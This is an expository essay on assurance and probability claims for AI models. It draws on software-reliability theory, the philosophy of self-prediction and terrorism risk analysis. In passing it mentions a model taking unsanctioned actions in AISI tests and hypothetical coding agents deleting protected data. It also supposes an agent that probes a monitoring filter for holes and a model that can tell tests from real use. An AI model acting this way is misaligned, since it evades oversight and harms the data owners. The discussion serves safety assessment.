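"Has no harmful disposition" could replace "has no faults" in these formulas if it has the same logical properties. Littlewood and Rushby require that perfection rule out failure on every use, and that it be a fact about the whole program, regardless of the next task. They reject "has a valid proof of correctness" as a substitute because a program can satisfy a flawed specification and still fail. "Passed every safety test" is unsuitable for a similar reason. The absence of a harmful disposition meets at least the second requirement, because it is a fact about the whole policy.

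But it doesn't strictly rule out failure, because sampling can still produce a harmful output as a slip. An assessor could count such slips separately and apply the formula only to deliberate choices. Alternatively, the assessor could settle for what Strigini and Povyakalo call "quasi-fault-freeness", where the better type of program has a very small failure rate, s, instead of none:

P(no failure in n uses) = c × (1 − s)ⁿ + (1 − c) × (1 − f)ⁿ

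If s is one in a billion, the first term falls by only 0.1% over a million uses. If s is one in a million, the term falls by 63%, and the approach no longer has the lower limit that made it attractive. The formula is therefore useful only if s is much smaller than 1/n.

Evidence of perfection is also harder to get for a language model. According to Bishop and colleagues, an expert might believe that a program is correct because it does something very simple, has a simple design and has passed some formal verification. They contrast this expert with one who knows that a program is too complex to be correct but is fairly confident that it rarely fails. At Sizewell B, nobody thought it plausible to claim perfection for the main protection software, which had about 100,000 lines of code. Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody has proved that any such model is free of harmful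 dispositions.

This comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect. Each extra line of code is another opportunity for a mistake, so a long program almost certainly contains some. But a model would have a harmful goal only if training produced a particular kind of motive, and even a very complex model might not have it. An assessor could therefore reasonably be highly confident that a model has no standing goal of destroying data. It is much harder to believe that no input, including one written for the purpose, would give the model a reason to destroy data.

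A claim that a model lacks a disposition is more plausible if it covers only a limited use. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues define perfection as never failing in a specific operating environment. An assessor could likewise claim that a coding agent has no disposition to destroy data on one company's tasks, with the access that the company gives it. According to Strigini and Povyakalo, a credence in perfection carries over to a new use only if the range of demands and the required responses are the same. Unlike a failure rate, it can carry over when the frequency of each demand changes, but any new kind of input calls for a new assessment.

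A single failure also reduces the credence that a program is perfect to zero, and the assessor then has to use a failure rate instead. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic, since engineers normally take a supposedly faultless product out of service after a failure and look for the cause. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, so nobody could then claim that the model was perfect in that respect under those test conditions.

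The possibly perfect part could instead be a simple program that monitors the model. Littlewood and Rushby consider pairing a complex program that is merely reliable with a simple one that is possibly perfect. An assessor can multiply the first program's failure rate by the probability that the second has any faults, since that probability doesn't depend on the task. This calculation pessimistically assumes that a faulty second program fails whenever the first one does. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates would be risky because both may fail on the same tasks.

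Suppose a coding agent tries to delete protected data on one task in 1,000, and there is a 1% probability that a simple filter meant to block such commands has a fault. Multiplying these gives one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding another one in 100,000 for problems that affect both the agent and the filter, such as a mistaken list of which data need protection, which brings the total to about two in 100,000.

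The pessimistic assumption already covers an agent that finds the hole every time it tries to delete something. But the multiplication is valid only if a fault in the filter does not change how often the agent tries. A goal-directed agent might try only after it has noticed a hole. It would then try much more often with a faulty filter than with a sound one, and the assessor would have to use the higher rate.

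### Whether credences about one model are arbitrary

The coding agent's low risk depends largely on the 95% credence that it is harmless, and a critic can object that this number is arbitrary. An insurer can count how many 60-year-old men die in a year, but this model did not come from a population of identical models, some harmful and some not. Lohn says there is fortunately little empirical evidence for assessing catastrophic AI risk, so experts often use their best guesses.

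Littlewood and Rushby treat a program as a random selection from all possible programs, where the nature of the problem and the methods of development determine how likely each program is. The probability of imperfection is the share of faulty programs among many such selections. For a language model, this could mean repeating the training many times with different random starting weights and a different order of training data. This approach gives the probability a clear meaning, but developers can't afford to train a large model thousands of times, and someone would still have to decide which features of the training to keep the same.

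Earlier models are an actual population, though a small one. Suppose a developer has trained 20 models in a similar way and none has shown a harmful disposition. If an assessor starts by treating every possible share of harmful models as equally likely, the credence that the next one is harmful is 1/22, or about 4.5%. Lowering that credence to one in a million would take about a million such models. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that this kind of argument is also weakened because the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters, and because nobody knows for certain that the old ones had no faults.

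Another reply to the objection is that forecasters can be accurate about unique events. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 5% of the events to which they assign a 5% probability actually happen. The events can all be different, because the relevant population is the forecaster's judgements. A forecaster's track record can therefore show that their 5% is more than a guess, even for a model unlike any other.

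Strigini and Povyakalo say that experts judge probabilities well only where they regularly find out how accurate their predictions were, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A specialist in critical software assesses relatively few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. Assessors of language models could get more practice by predicting test results before seeing them, but this would mostly train them to judge what tests reveal. No one could live long enough to check whether the events they judged to be one-in-a-million happened at that rate.

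Rushby and colleagues propose asking aircraft certifiers for frequencies instead, such as how many of 100 software systems that met a given set of requirements would ever fail because of a particular type of error. Researchers could compare the answers with the records of systems already in use. They could easily ask the same question about 100 models that had passed a given set of tests, but few models have long service records to check the answers against.

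De Finetti defined a credence by the price a person considers fair for a bet, which doesn't require a population. An assessor with a credence of 5% that researchers will discover a harmful disposition in the model within a year considers £5 the fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if they do. People who release models make similar bets, even if they state no probabilities. If a release would earn £1 million and a harmful disposition would cost £100 million, releasing the model makes money on average only if the probability of the disposition is below 1%.

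This shows that credences about a single model are meaningful and hard to avoid, but not that any particular credence is correct. The bets are also hard to settle. Without a deadline, a bet that the model is harmless may never pay out, because an untried input could still reveal a harmful disposition. Setting a deadline solves this, but the price then reflects the probability that a harmful disposition is found in time, which may be much lower than the probability that the model has one.

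How much the disagreement matters depends on how far ahead the assessors need to predict. Suppose one assessor is 95% confident that the coding agent is harmless, another is 50% confident, and both use the worst-case method after 19,000 clean tests. For the next 19,000 tasks, the first would put the probability of a harmful act at no more than 1.3%, and the second at no more than 17%. For the next million tasks, these limits would be 4.6% and 47%, only slightly below their initial credences of 5% and 50% that the agent is not harmless.

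## Whether an act still being decided can have a probability

Assessors of an AI model often assign credences to choices it has not yet made. Some philosophers argue that nobody can rationally have a credence about their own choice while still making it. Others argue that some choices defeat any forecast, or that a free act has no chance at all. If any of these arguments applied to an outside assessor, a one-in-a-million probability of a deliberate act could be meaningless no matter how many tests supported it.

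### The thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction

Suppose Anna is choosing between red and white wine. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977, and Isaac Levi in several later works, that while she is deciding, she should not have any credence that she will choose white. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the thesis. In the weak version, while Anna is still deciding, she can't be certain that she will choose an option or that she won't. In the strong version, she can't give her options any probability at all. The weak version is fairly plausible, because it is odd to deliberate about something you are sure you won't do. But it allows her a credence of one in a million that she will choose an option, which the strong version would rule out.

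### The betting argument

Spohn and Levi both treat a credence as a betting rate, much as de Finetti did. The rate is the price a person considers fair for a bet, divided by the prize. This approach fails when Anna bets on her own act.

Rabinowicz illustrates Spohn's version of the argument with an example, given here in pounds. Suppose drinking white wine rather than red is worth £4 to Anna. Someone offers her a ticket that costs £10 and pays £15 if she drinks red. She would gain £5, which is more than £4, so she buys the ticket and drinks red. If the ticket instead cost £4 and paid £6, she would gain only £2, so she would turn it down and drink white. The price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases. Her willingness to bet therefore depends on how much she would gain, and no ratio of price to prize can represent her credence.

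In Levi's version, Anna chooses the wine and the bet together. Suppose white wine is worth £10 to her and red £6, and the bet is a ticket that costs £99 and pays £100 if she drinks white.

| | Buys the ticket | Does not buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks white | £11 | £10 |
| Drinks red | −£93 | £6 |

At any price below £100, Anna's best plan is to buy the ticket and drink white, and at exactly £100 she loses nothing by buying. Her fair price is therefore the full £100 prize, so her credence that she will drink white is 1. But by the weak thesis, if she is certain to drink white, red is no longer an option. The same reasoning applies whenever one option is best, so the principles of rational choice would never have anything to rule out. Levi (2007) avoids this result in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* by denying that Anna has a credence about her options while she deliberates.

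Rabinowicz accepts that Anna has no ordinary betting rate for her own choice. He rejects the assumption that a credence must be a betting rate, because offering a bet on an event can change the event's probability. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), gives the example of a man who is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he might lie awake worrying about it. The bet would not measure the confidence he had before anyone offered it. Levi says his argument depends on credences being betting rates, so this reply rejects his premise but does not dispute his arithmetic.

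Rabinowicz also describes a bet that could measure Anna's credence. She agrees to either buy or sell a ticket with price C and prize S, without knowing which the bookmaker will demand. If her credence is P, buying is worth P × S − C on average, and selling is worth C − P × S. One is the negative of the other, so if she wants to avoid an expected loss on either side, she agrees only if both are zero, which means that P = C/S. The agreement gives her no reason to prefer either wine, because she doesn't know which side of the bet she will be on. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about what a bookmaker will demand.

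Hájek disputes other steps in Levi's argument. Anna can doubt that she will choose rationally. Even if she is sure she will, she may not yet know which choice is rational, and she deliberates to find out. She may also be able to do something she is certain she won't do, such as drink a shot of petrol.

### Whether such a credence has a use

Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't depend on bets. In standard decision theory, the expected value of an act A is

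EU(A) = Σₛ P(s given A) × u(A, s),

where s is a possible state of the world and u(A, s) is how good the result of A would be in that state. Anna's credence that she will do A does not appear in the formula. Since it can't affect her choice, Spohn sees no sense in attributing it to her.

The decision theorist James Joyce draws the opposite conclusion, that there is no need to ban the credence. He agrees that it is a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", but points out that the formula already prevents it. Hájek adds that a credence can record Anna's uncertainty, whether or not she uses it to choose.

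Having a credence about a choice while still making it may also be useful. Rabinowicz suggests that Anna can save time by giving little thought to unattractive options that she is unlikely to choose. He also mentions a well-known puzzle in which a man must choose between two cities and believes that Death has predicted where he will go. The more the man leans towards Damascus, the more likely it becomes that Death is waiting there, so he starts to lean towards Aleppo, and the same thing happens. His credence about his own choice helps to explain why he can't settle. Brian Skyrms developed a theory of deliberation around this kind of feedback, in which an agent repeatedly raises her credence that she will choose the options that currently look better than average.

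Levi replies that a credence is useless in deliberation if Anna can't use it to calculate expected values. But he accepts that she could have one without contradicting herself. He therefore objects to giving it a role in her decision, which is weaker than claiming that the act has no probability.

### Marathons and lotteries

In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova thinks wine is too easy an example. Following Berislav Marušić, she considers someone who has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions and is deciding whether to train for a marathon. In a second case, the runner would certainly stick to her training, but she has only a 30% chance of winning a place in the marathon through a lottery. A bookmaker who only wants to predict whether she will run should offer the same odds in both cases.

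Vavova argues that the runner herself should treat sticking to her training differently from winning a lottery, because only the training is up to her. If she thinks of her resolve as another lottery, she is wrong about what she controls, and this mistake may cause her to give up.

The runner should still take her record into account. Vavova compares her to a smoker who knows how hard it is to quit and arranges support beforehand. Vavova concludes only that deliberation complicates prediction. One way to develop this is to let the runner's credence in her success be above 30% while she accepts that the objective chance is 30%. This violates the Principal Principle, which ties credences to known chances. Another way is to treat her record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds.

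The second suggestion is more promising. If the runner makes 100 such resolutions, has a credence of 60% that she will keep each one, and keeps 30, her credences are badly calibrated. Her record also includes times when she felt just as determined as she does now. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) likewise finds no reason to ban self-prediction from deliberation completely, although it argues for limiting its role.

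### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that much of this disagreement is about terminology. They imagine that Miss Marple is 75% confident at lunchtime that the butler committed a murder. She then learns something new and spends the afternoon working out what it means. The facts are the same whether we say that she has no credence about the butler that afternoon or that her credence stays at 75% until she replaces it.

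This helps to answer one of Hájek's objections. He argues that if Anna's credence disappears when she starts to deliberate and returns when she has decided, neither change follows the usual rule for updating credences on evidence. Liu and Price reply that any real thinker has such gaps in their credences while working through new information, and that deciding is one way of updating your view of what you will do.

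They also defend a more substantial version of the thesis. If someone asks Anna whether she believes it is raining, she thinks about the weather, not about her own mind. Philosophers call this feature of belief transparency. Similarly, if a guest house owner asks her at breakfast whether she will have toast, she considers whether to have it. If the owner then asks whether she expects to order toast today, she again has to decide whether to have it. She could answer a question about tomorrow's breakfast by thinking about her habits, but while she is deciding about today's, she learns what she will do by making the decision, not by studying evidence about herself.

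In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price use this to reconcile Joyce and Levi. Joyce counts a half-formed intention as a kind of belief, so he would say Anna has a credence about her choice as soon as she starts to lean towards white. But he also holds that she may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to choose, which is close to Levi's position in different words.

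Some systems could predict their own choices more easily than Anna can. Liu and Price imagine a creature that decides by tossing an internal coin and can consider the odds while the coin is in the air. Another creature has to unplug its whole processor and toss that, so it can't consider anything until it has chosen. A reasoning model is somewhat like the first creature, because it can write down an estimate of what it will do before the software draws the decisive token.

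### The observer's credence

None of these arguments prevents an observer from having a credence about Anna's choice. If her friend Ben bets on it without telling her, the bet gives her no reason to choose either wine, so his betting rate can measure his credence as usual. He may also use that credence to decide which bottle to open. According to Rabinowicz, Levi himself allows people to predict other people's choices and their own later ones.

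The strong thesis does affect some of an agent's credences about events other than her own acts. Rabinowicz shows that if an event E depends on whether she does A, then

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E given not A)] / [P(E given A) − P(E given not A)].

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a coding agent, and let E be the event that the agent destroys a customer's data this year. The developer thinks the probability of E is 1% if the agent goes on sale and zero if it doesn't. An overall credence of 0.4% in E would then imply a 40% credence that the developer will release the agent. According to the strong thesis, the developer can't have either credence while making the decision. But the developer can still have the conditional probability of 1%, which is the figure needed in a safety case for the release.

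A model that predicts the behaviour of its own copies might be a harder case. Hájek imagines having a twin who faces the same decision and who he believes will choose exactly as he does. If the strong thesis is right, he could not have a credence about his twin's choice while making his own. The thesis would also mean that a model deciding whether to break a rule could not have a credence about whether an identical copy would break it in the same situation, though a human assessor could.

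### The rebel and the prediction machine

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019) gives an argument that does affect observers. Researchers have a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy, as long as those people haven't seen its prediction. One of the subjects, Bob, is a rebel. If someone predicts that he will do something with a probability of at least 50%, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. The researchers ask the machine whether Bob will press a button if they show him its answer. If the answer is 90%, he doesn't press the button, and if the answer is 10%, he does.

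Askell shows that three assumptions can't all be true:

- Prediction: there is a process f that always accurately predicts the outcome of any process.
- Rebellion: there is a process g that, when given a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- Co-implementation: g successfully runs with f's prediction as its input.

If g receives f's prediction as input, either g does what f predicted and fails to rebel against it, or g does something else and the prediction is wrong.

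Other paradoxes of self-reference have the same structure. In the halting problem, computer scientists reject the equivalent of Prediction, because no program can work out whether any given program will eventually stop on any given input. In the grandfather paradox, most people reject the equivalent of Rebellion and conclude that a time traveller can't kill his own grandfather. Someone who rejects Co-implementation in Bob's case would have to explain why the machine and Bob can never communicate. The machine might break down whenever the researchers try the experiment, but there is no independent reason to expect this.

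Rejecting Rebellion might work for self-prediction, if Bob can't help forming an accurate view of what he will do just before he does it. It is much less plausible when the forecast comes from someone else, because even a very short program could read a forecast and do the opposite. Bob could also defy a forecast rationally. If he enjoys proving people wrong, the forecast gives him a real reason to defy it, so Joyce's warning about fallacious reasoning does not apply. Askell is therefore willing to accept that even someone with full information could not predict some acts, but doubts that this should worry us much, since it happens where the prediction affects the act.

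The argument also allows an accurate forecast that Bob never sees. If the researchers show him 90%, they know from his rule that he won't press the button, so they can write 0% on a second sheet and hide it from him. For a fixed policy, an announced forecast is part of the input x. The probabilities that the model acts after reading "90%" and after reading "10%" are two values of q(x), and both exist even if neither matches the number in the text. The same applies to a reasoning model's written estimate of its own behaviour, which becomes part of the input for every later token, and to a defender's forecast that attackers read.

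### When an announced forecast can be right

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, but a forecaster can often allow for this effect, as Herbert Simon showed for elections in 1954 and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed for economic forecasts the same year. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but each percentage point above 50% in a published forecast lowers her share by half a point because some supporters stay at home. If a pollster announces 60%, the candidate will get 55%, but if the pollster announces 56.7%, she will get about 56.7%, as forecast.

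Let F(p) be the result if the forecaster announces p. An announcement is correct if F(p) = p, and such a p is called a fixed point. If F is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, it has at least one fixed point between 0 and 1. The difference F(p) − p can't be negative when p is 0 or positive when p is 1, so it must equal zero somewhere in that range.

This result does not apply to Bob because his behaviour jumps. F(p) is 1 for every forecast below 50% and 0 for every forecast from 50% upwards, so it never equals p. For anyone who chooses between two acts without randomness, F can only be 0 or 1, so it must jump if the forecast makes any difference. An announced forecast can still be correct when F jumps. For a conformist who presses the button exactly when the forecast is at least 50%, announcing either 0% or 100% would be correct.

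Sampling can smooth out a rebel's response to a forecast. Suppose a language model reads a forecast p of the probability that it will choose "press", then chooses between the tokens "press" and "wait". The score for "press" exceeds the score for "wait" by 10 × (0.3 − p), so the model favours pressing less as the forecast rises. This table shows how often it presses at two temperatures and under greedy decoding.

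| Announced probability of pressing | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 95% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 88% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 32% | 45% | 12% | 0% |
| 36% | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.2% | almost 0% | 0% |
| Correct announcement | 35.8% | 30.8% | none |

Under greedy decoding, the model behaves like Bob with a threshold of 30%. At temperature 0.1, a correct announcement exists, but the forecaster has to be very precise, since the model presses only 12% of the time when told 32%. The table also shows that a correct announcement need not be reassuring. If the developer told this model that its probability of pressing was one in a million, it would almost certainly press.

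Continuity is only an approximation for a real language model, because the forecast arrives as text. The model might respond very differently to "49%" and "50%". If the forecaster announces whole percentages, and the probability of the act never changes by more than two points between adjacent percentages, then some announcement is correct to within 1.5 points. If the probability jumps by more than that, there may be no announcement that is even roughly correct.

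### Chance in a deterministic machine

These arguments don't undermine the credence of an assessor who keeps the forecast private, but q(x) might still not be an objective chance. Most of a computer's operations are deterministic, meaning that the machine's earlier state and inputs settle what happens next.

Lewis took the chance of an event to depend on the history of the world so far and the laws of nature. In a deterministic world these already settle what happens, so he denied that such a world has chances between 0 and 1. Jonathan Schaffer defended a similar view in 2007, arguing in part that an event can have a chance above zero only if it could happen with the same history and laws. In a deterministic world only one future meets that condition, so every chance is 0 or 1.

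Barry Loewer objects that physics needs probabilities even where its laws are deterministic. Statistical mechanics, for example, explains why ice melts in warm water with a probability distribution over the possible arrangements of the molecules. Loewer would add such a distribution over the initial state of the universe to Lewis's best theory of the world, because it makes the theory much more informative and only slightly less simple. The expanded theory then implies chances for coins and ice cubes. Luke Glynn, and also Christian List and Marcus Pivato, instead connect chance to a level of description. A process may have only one possible outcome when described particle by particle, but several when described in the coarser terms of biology or psychology.

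A tossed coin shows why these chances do not seem arbitrary. A tiny change in the speed of the spin turns heads into tails, so almost any smooth spread of speeds produces heads about half the time. People can disagree about how hard the next person will toss the coin and still agree that the chance of heads is 50%.

Under greedy decoding, with the input, the chips and the batch of requests all fixed, nothing is comparable to the spin. The chance that the model takes a harmful action is 0 or 1 on Lewis's view, and also on Loewer's when the description is this complete. If the description leaves out how busy the server is, Loewer can allow a chance between 0 and 1, since rounding differences might change the output. He can also allow an intermediate chance that the next task will be one on which the model does harm. In a fully deterministic world, Lewis could treat both of these probabilities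 only as credences.

For sampled output, much depends on where the random numbers come from. Suppose the software starts from one of about 4.3 billion possible seeds, and about 4,300 of them lead the model to delete a database. Then q(x) is one in a million. Once the software has picked a seed, Lewis would put the chance of deletion at 0 or 1. If a quantum event that the past doesn't settle determines the seed, he can accept a chance of one in a million until that event happens. Loewer can accept that chance even if the seed comes from something deterministic, such as the exact time on a clock, as long as the times are spread evenly enough over the seeds.

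On either view, an assessor with no information about the seed should have a credence of one in a million. The difference matters to someone who knows or can choose the seed, since that person could know in advance that the model will delete the database.

### Replaying a free choice

The remaining argument is about freedom. In a 2000 paper, Peter van Inwagen imagines that Alice is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, and that the past and the laws of nature leave both possible. After she tells the truth, God repeatedly returns the universe to exactly its earlier state and lets it run again. Alice sometimes lies and sometimes tells the truth. Van Inwagen expects the share of truthful replays to settle near some value, perhaps 50% or 70%, as the number of replays grows. Anyone watching would conclude that the result of the next replay is a matter of chance. But if it is only a matter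 of chance whether Alice tells the truth, it is hard to see how it can be up to her.

Van Inwagen uses the argument to show how puzzling free will is, since he also thinks determinism would rule it out. Many philosophers reply that an act can have a chance and still be free. Lara Buchak (2013) questions the earlier assumption that the share of truthful replays would settle. If a free act has no objective chance, there is no reason to expect the share to settle. Alice might tell the truth once, then lie ten times, tell the truth 100 times, lie 1,000 times, and so on. The share of truthful replays would keep swinging between about 9% and 91%. On Buchak's view, someone who believes free acts are undetermined can also believe they have no chances.

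If this is right, Alice's act has no objective chance, but an observer can still have a credence about it. Ben might know that Alice has told the truth in 19 of 20 similar situations and be 95% confident that she will do so again. But there would be no objective chance for his credence to match, and no guarantee that her rate of truth-telling would settle near 95% in the long run.

Assessors can carry out something close to this replay on a language model. Under greedy decoding, or with the seed restored, every replay on the same chips and batch has the same result. If the assessor uses a new random seed for each run, the share of runs with a harmful action settles toward q(x), because every run draws from the same fixed distribution. Buchak's reply therefore can't show that a fixed policy's act lacks a probability. Van Inwagen might conclude that the model is not free, but an action can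 be a deliberate choice without being free in his sense, as long as it depends on what the model represents as the consequences.

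## Choices that depend on what the tester does

If an assessor keeps a forecast secret, no one can read it and do the opposite, as the rebel does in Askell's example. But people and AI systems can still act on information that the assessor doesn't have. Terrorism risk analysts have argued since 2008 about whether they can assign probabilities to the acts of adversaries who use such information. The same problem affects tests of AI models, because a model may be able to tell a test from real use.

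### Probabilities for terrorists' choices

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed an assessment of the risk from 28 biological agents, including anthrax. It used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method from nuclear safety that breaks an accident down into a sequence of events and gives each event a probability. The possible sequences form an event tree. The DHS tree had 17 stages, and at 12 of them the outcome was a decision by the terrorists, such as which target to attack or how to spread the agent. Experts supplied probabilities for these decisions, as they would for the failure of a valve in a reactor.

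A committee of the US National Research Council criticised this approach in *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008), arguing that the probability of an adversary's choice should be an output of the analysis, not an input. If scientists discovered that one of the biological agents was far deadlier than they had thought, the DHS model would predict more deaths from it, but the probability that terrorists would choose it would stay the same. The committee also considered fixed probabilities inappropriate when terrorists can observe and react to US decisions. It expected every probability in the tree to change after any detected attack, so DHS could not treat attacks as arriving at a constant rate.

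Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, use the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an illustration. Before the attacks, experts would have assigned small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to planes as the weapon. Multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant, although the attackers did not choose at random. This argument is weaker than their others, because any detailed scenario has a small probability. If 10,000 scenarios each have a probability of one in a million, the probability that one of them happens is still about 1%. The more serious problem is that terrorists look for the scenarios that work best, so experts might estimate the total probability correctly and still protect the wrong targets.

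DHS (2008) reviewed the committee's draft report and included a defence of PRA by Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt and a poll of seven risk experts. Five agreed that PRA and event trees are useful for analysing terrorism. The other two had reservations about relying on PRA alone, but wanted to add other methods to it rather than replace it. The poll was about these methods in general, and the experts did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment.

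Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) continued the defence in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. They hold that all probabilities are conditional on "our current state of knowledge", and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural or engineered systems. In the earlier note, Ezell and von Winterfeldt suggest that analysts start from current defences and what they know about terrorists' motives and capabilities, then reassess the probabilities whenever the defences change. They concede that absolute probabilities of attack are very hard to judge, but say comparisons are easier. For example, many people would agree that a radiological attack is more likely than a nuclear one.

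This is a good argument for treating attack probabilities as credences. A defender can have a credence about an attack just as a geologist can have one about an earthquake. But the defender can't use a credence that assumes today's defences to predict what will happen under different ones. Guarding one port may send terrorists to another, whereas strengthening one bridge doesn't make an earthquake more likely at the next.

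### Estimates that change the attack

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, attack a formula that Ezell and colleagues support:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences of success.

Suppose the defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker sees the ranking. He always chooses the third, because the defender may be ready for the top two and the bottom two may be too hard. Whichever two attacks the experts rank highest then have a probability of zero. A different attacker might know little about what works and choose the attack that the defender considers most likely to succeed. A random ranking would then be as accurate as an expert one, because the attacker would follow either.

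The formula can also be ambiguous when the attacker sees nothing. Suppose an attack's chance of success varies from day to day, with every value between 0% and 100% equally likely, and the attacker knows each day's value. If he attacks on the first day it is at least 50%, he waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. If he waits until it is at least 90%, he waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. The second factor in the formula therefore depends partly on how long he is willing to wait.

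Past records can mislead the defender in a similar way. In another example, Brown and Cox imagine a defender who has records of two types of attack but can't tell which attackers were well trained.

| Attackers | Successful A attacks | Successful B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

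B succeeds about twice as often as A for both groups. But elite attackers have mostly chosen A, so the defender, who sees only the last row, concludes that A is about four times as likely to succeed as B. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and everyone switches to B, the overall success rate rises from 29% to about 49%, assuming each group's success rate at B stays the same. The defender would expect it to fall to 11%.

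### An attacker who does research first

The main example in Brown and Cox has two possible attacks, A and B. Both sides initially believe that A has a 0.3 probability of success and B 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can defend one target heavily, which would reduce the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which would reduce the deaths at either target to 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one attack and wants only to succeed, so he chooses the attack more likely to succeed.

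A conventional analysis predicts that he will choose B and recommends defending B heavily. But suppose he can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 0.6 probability that it would, in which case he attempts B and succeeds. Otherwise he attempts A, which has a 0.3 probability of success. On average, defending B heavily saves

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives,

while splitting the defence saves

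0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives.

If he can learn nothing useful, he always attempts B. The same is true if research would only move B's probability of success to 0.4 or 0.8 and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, because B would still be ahead. If he can find out whether each attack would work, and prefers A when both would, he attempts A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. He does nothing if he learns that both would fail. The same arithmetic gives the lives saved in each case:

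| What the attacker can find out | P(attempts A) | P(attempts B) | Lives saved by defending B heavily | Lives saved by splitting the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether B would work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether each would work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

The defender has the same information about A and B in every row, but the probability of each attack changes, and so does the best defence. The attacker never needs to see the defender's estimate.

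The last row has the lowest probability of an attack, because it is the only one where the attacker might do nothing. Brown and Cox conclude from this that the defender's risk is lowest there, but without any defence, an average of 720,000 people would die in the last row and 600,000 in the middle one. An attacker who does more research attacks less often, but his attacks succeed more often.

### Whether an attack probability can be unmeasurable

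Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, reply that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. They add that if the attacker's "information partition" is finer than the defender's, the probabilities of the attacker's actions can be "mathematically unmeasurable" for the defender.

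An observer's information partition groups together the situations that the observer can't tell apart. In the example, B would work in some situations and fail in others. These form a single group for the defender, but the attacker can separate them by doing research. A quantity is measurable for an observer if it is constant within each of the observer's groups. After the research, the attacker's probability of attempting B is 1 if B would work and 0 if it wouldn't. This probability varies within the defender's single group, so it is not measurable for the defender.

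This means that the defender's information does not determine what the attacker will do. It does not mean that the defender can't have a probability for it. The Bayesian reply is to average over what the attacker may know:

P(attack | K) = Σᵢ P(i | K) × P(attack | i, K).

Here K is what the defender knows, and i is one possible state of the attacker's knowledge. For B, the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The defender can measure this average, and Brown and Cox use it to get the 0.6 in the first row of the table.

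The average is enough to predict one attack, but several attacks can depend on the same unknown fact, just as copies of a model can share an unknown disposition. If ten attackers each research B, and whether B works doesn't change from one attacker to the next, then either all ten attempt it or none does, so the probability that at least one attempts it is still 60%.

The case is harder for the Bayesian when the defender doesn't know what research the attacker can do, and therefore which row of the table applies. Brown and Cox call the pairs of probabilities an uncertainty set and recommend the defence with the lowest expected loss in the worst case. Expected deaths could be as high as 612,000 if the defender heavily defends A and 342,000 if it heavily defends B, but they are at most 144,000 if it splits the defence.

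A Bayesian would instead give each row a credence. If each gets one-third, the attacker attempts A with probability about 23%, attempts B with about 67% and does nothing with about 9%. Splitting the defence saves 544,000 lives on average and defending B heavily saves 486,000, so both methods recommend the split. But if the defender rules out the last row and has a credence of more than 37.5% that the attacker can learn nothing useful, the Bayesian method recommends defending B heavily, while the worst-case method still recommends the split.

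The remaining disagreement is about whether such credences are good enough to act on. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's research as evidence that expert probabilities for political events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell pointed to a US military system for predicting crises, whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox reply by citing an evaluation of that system, which found that naive models could come close to these standards using little more than whether a conflict was already under way. Such models miss every outbreak and every end of a conflict. Accuracy can be just as misleading for an AI agent that deliberately destroys data on one task in a million. A forecaster who always predicts that the agent won't destroy data is right 99.9999% of the time but misses every case in which it does.

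### Deriving the probability from the attacker's goals

Parnell and colleagues describe three alternatives that the committee proposed, all of which calculate the attacker's best actions instead of asking experts how likely each action is. In one, the defender invests in defences, the attacker sees them and responds, and the defender then limits the damage with the resources available. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) develops a probabilistic version of this defender–attacker–defender model, which includes uncertainty about whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does.

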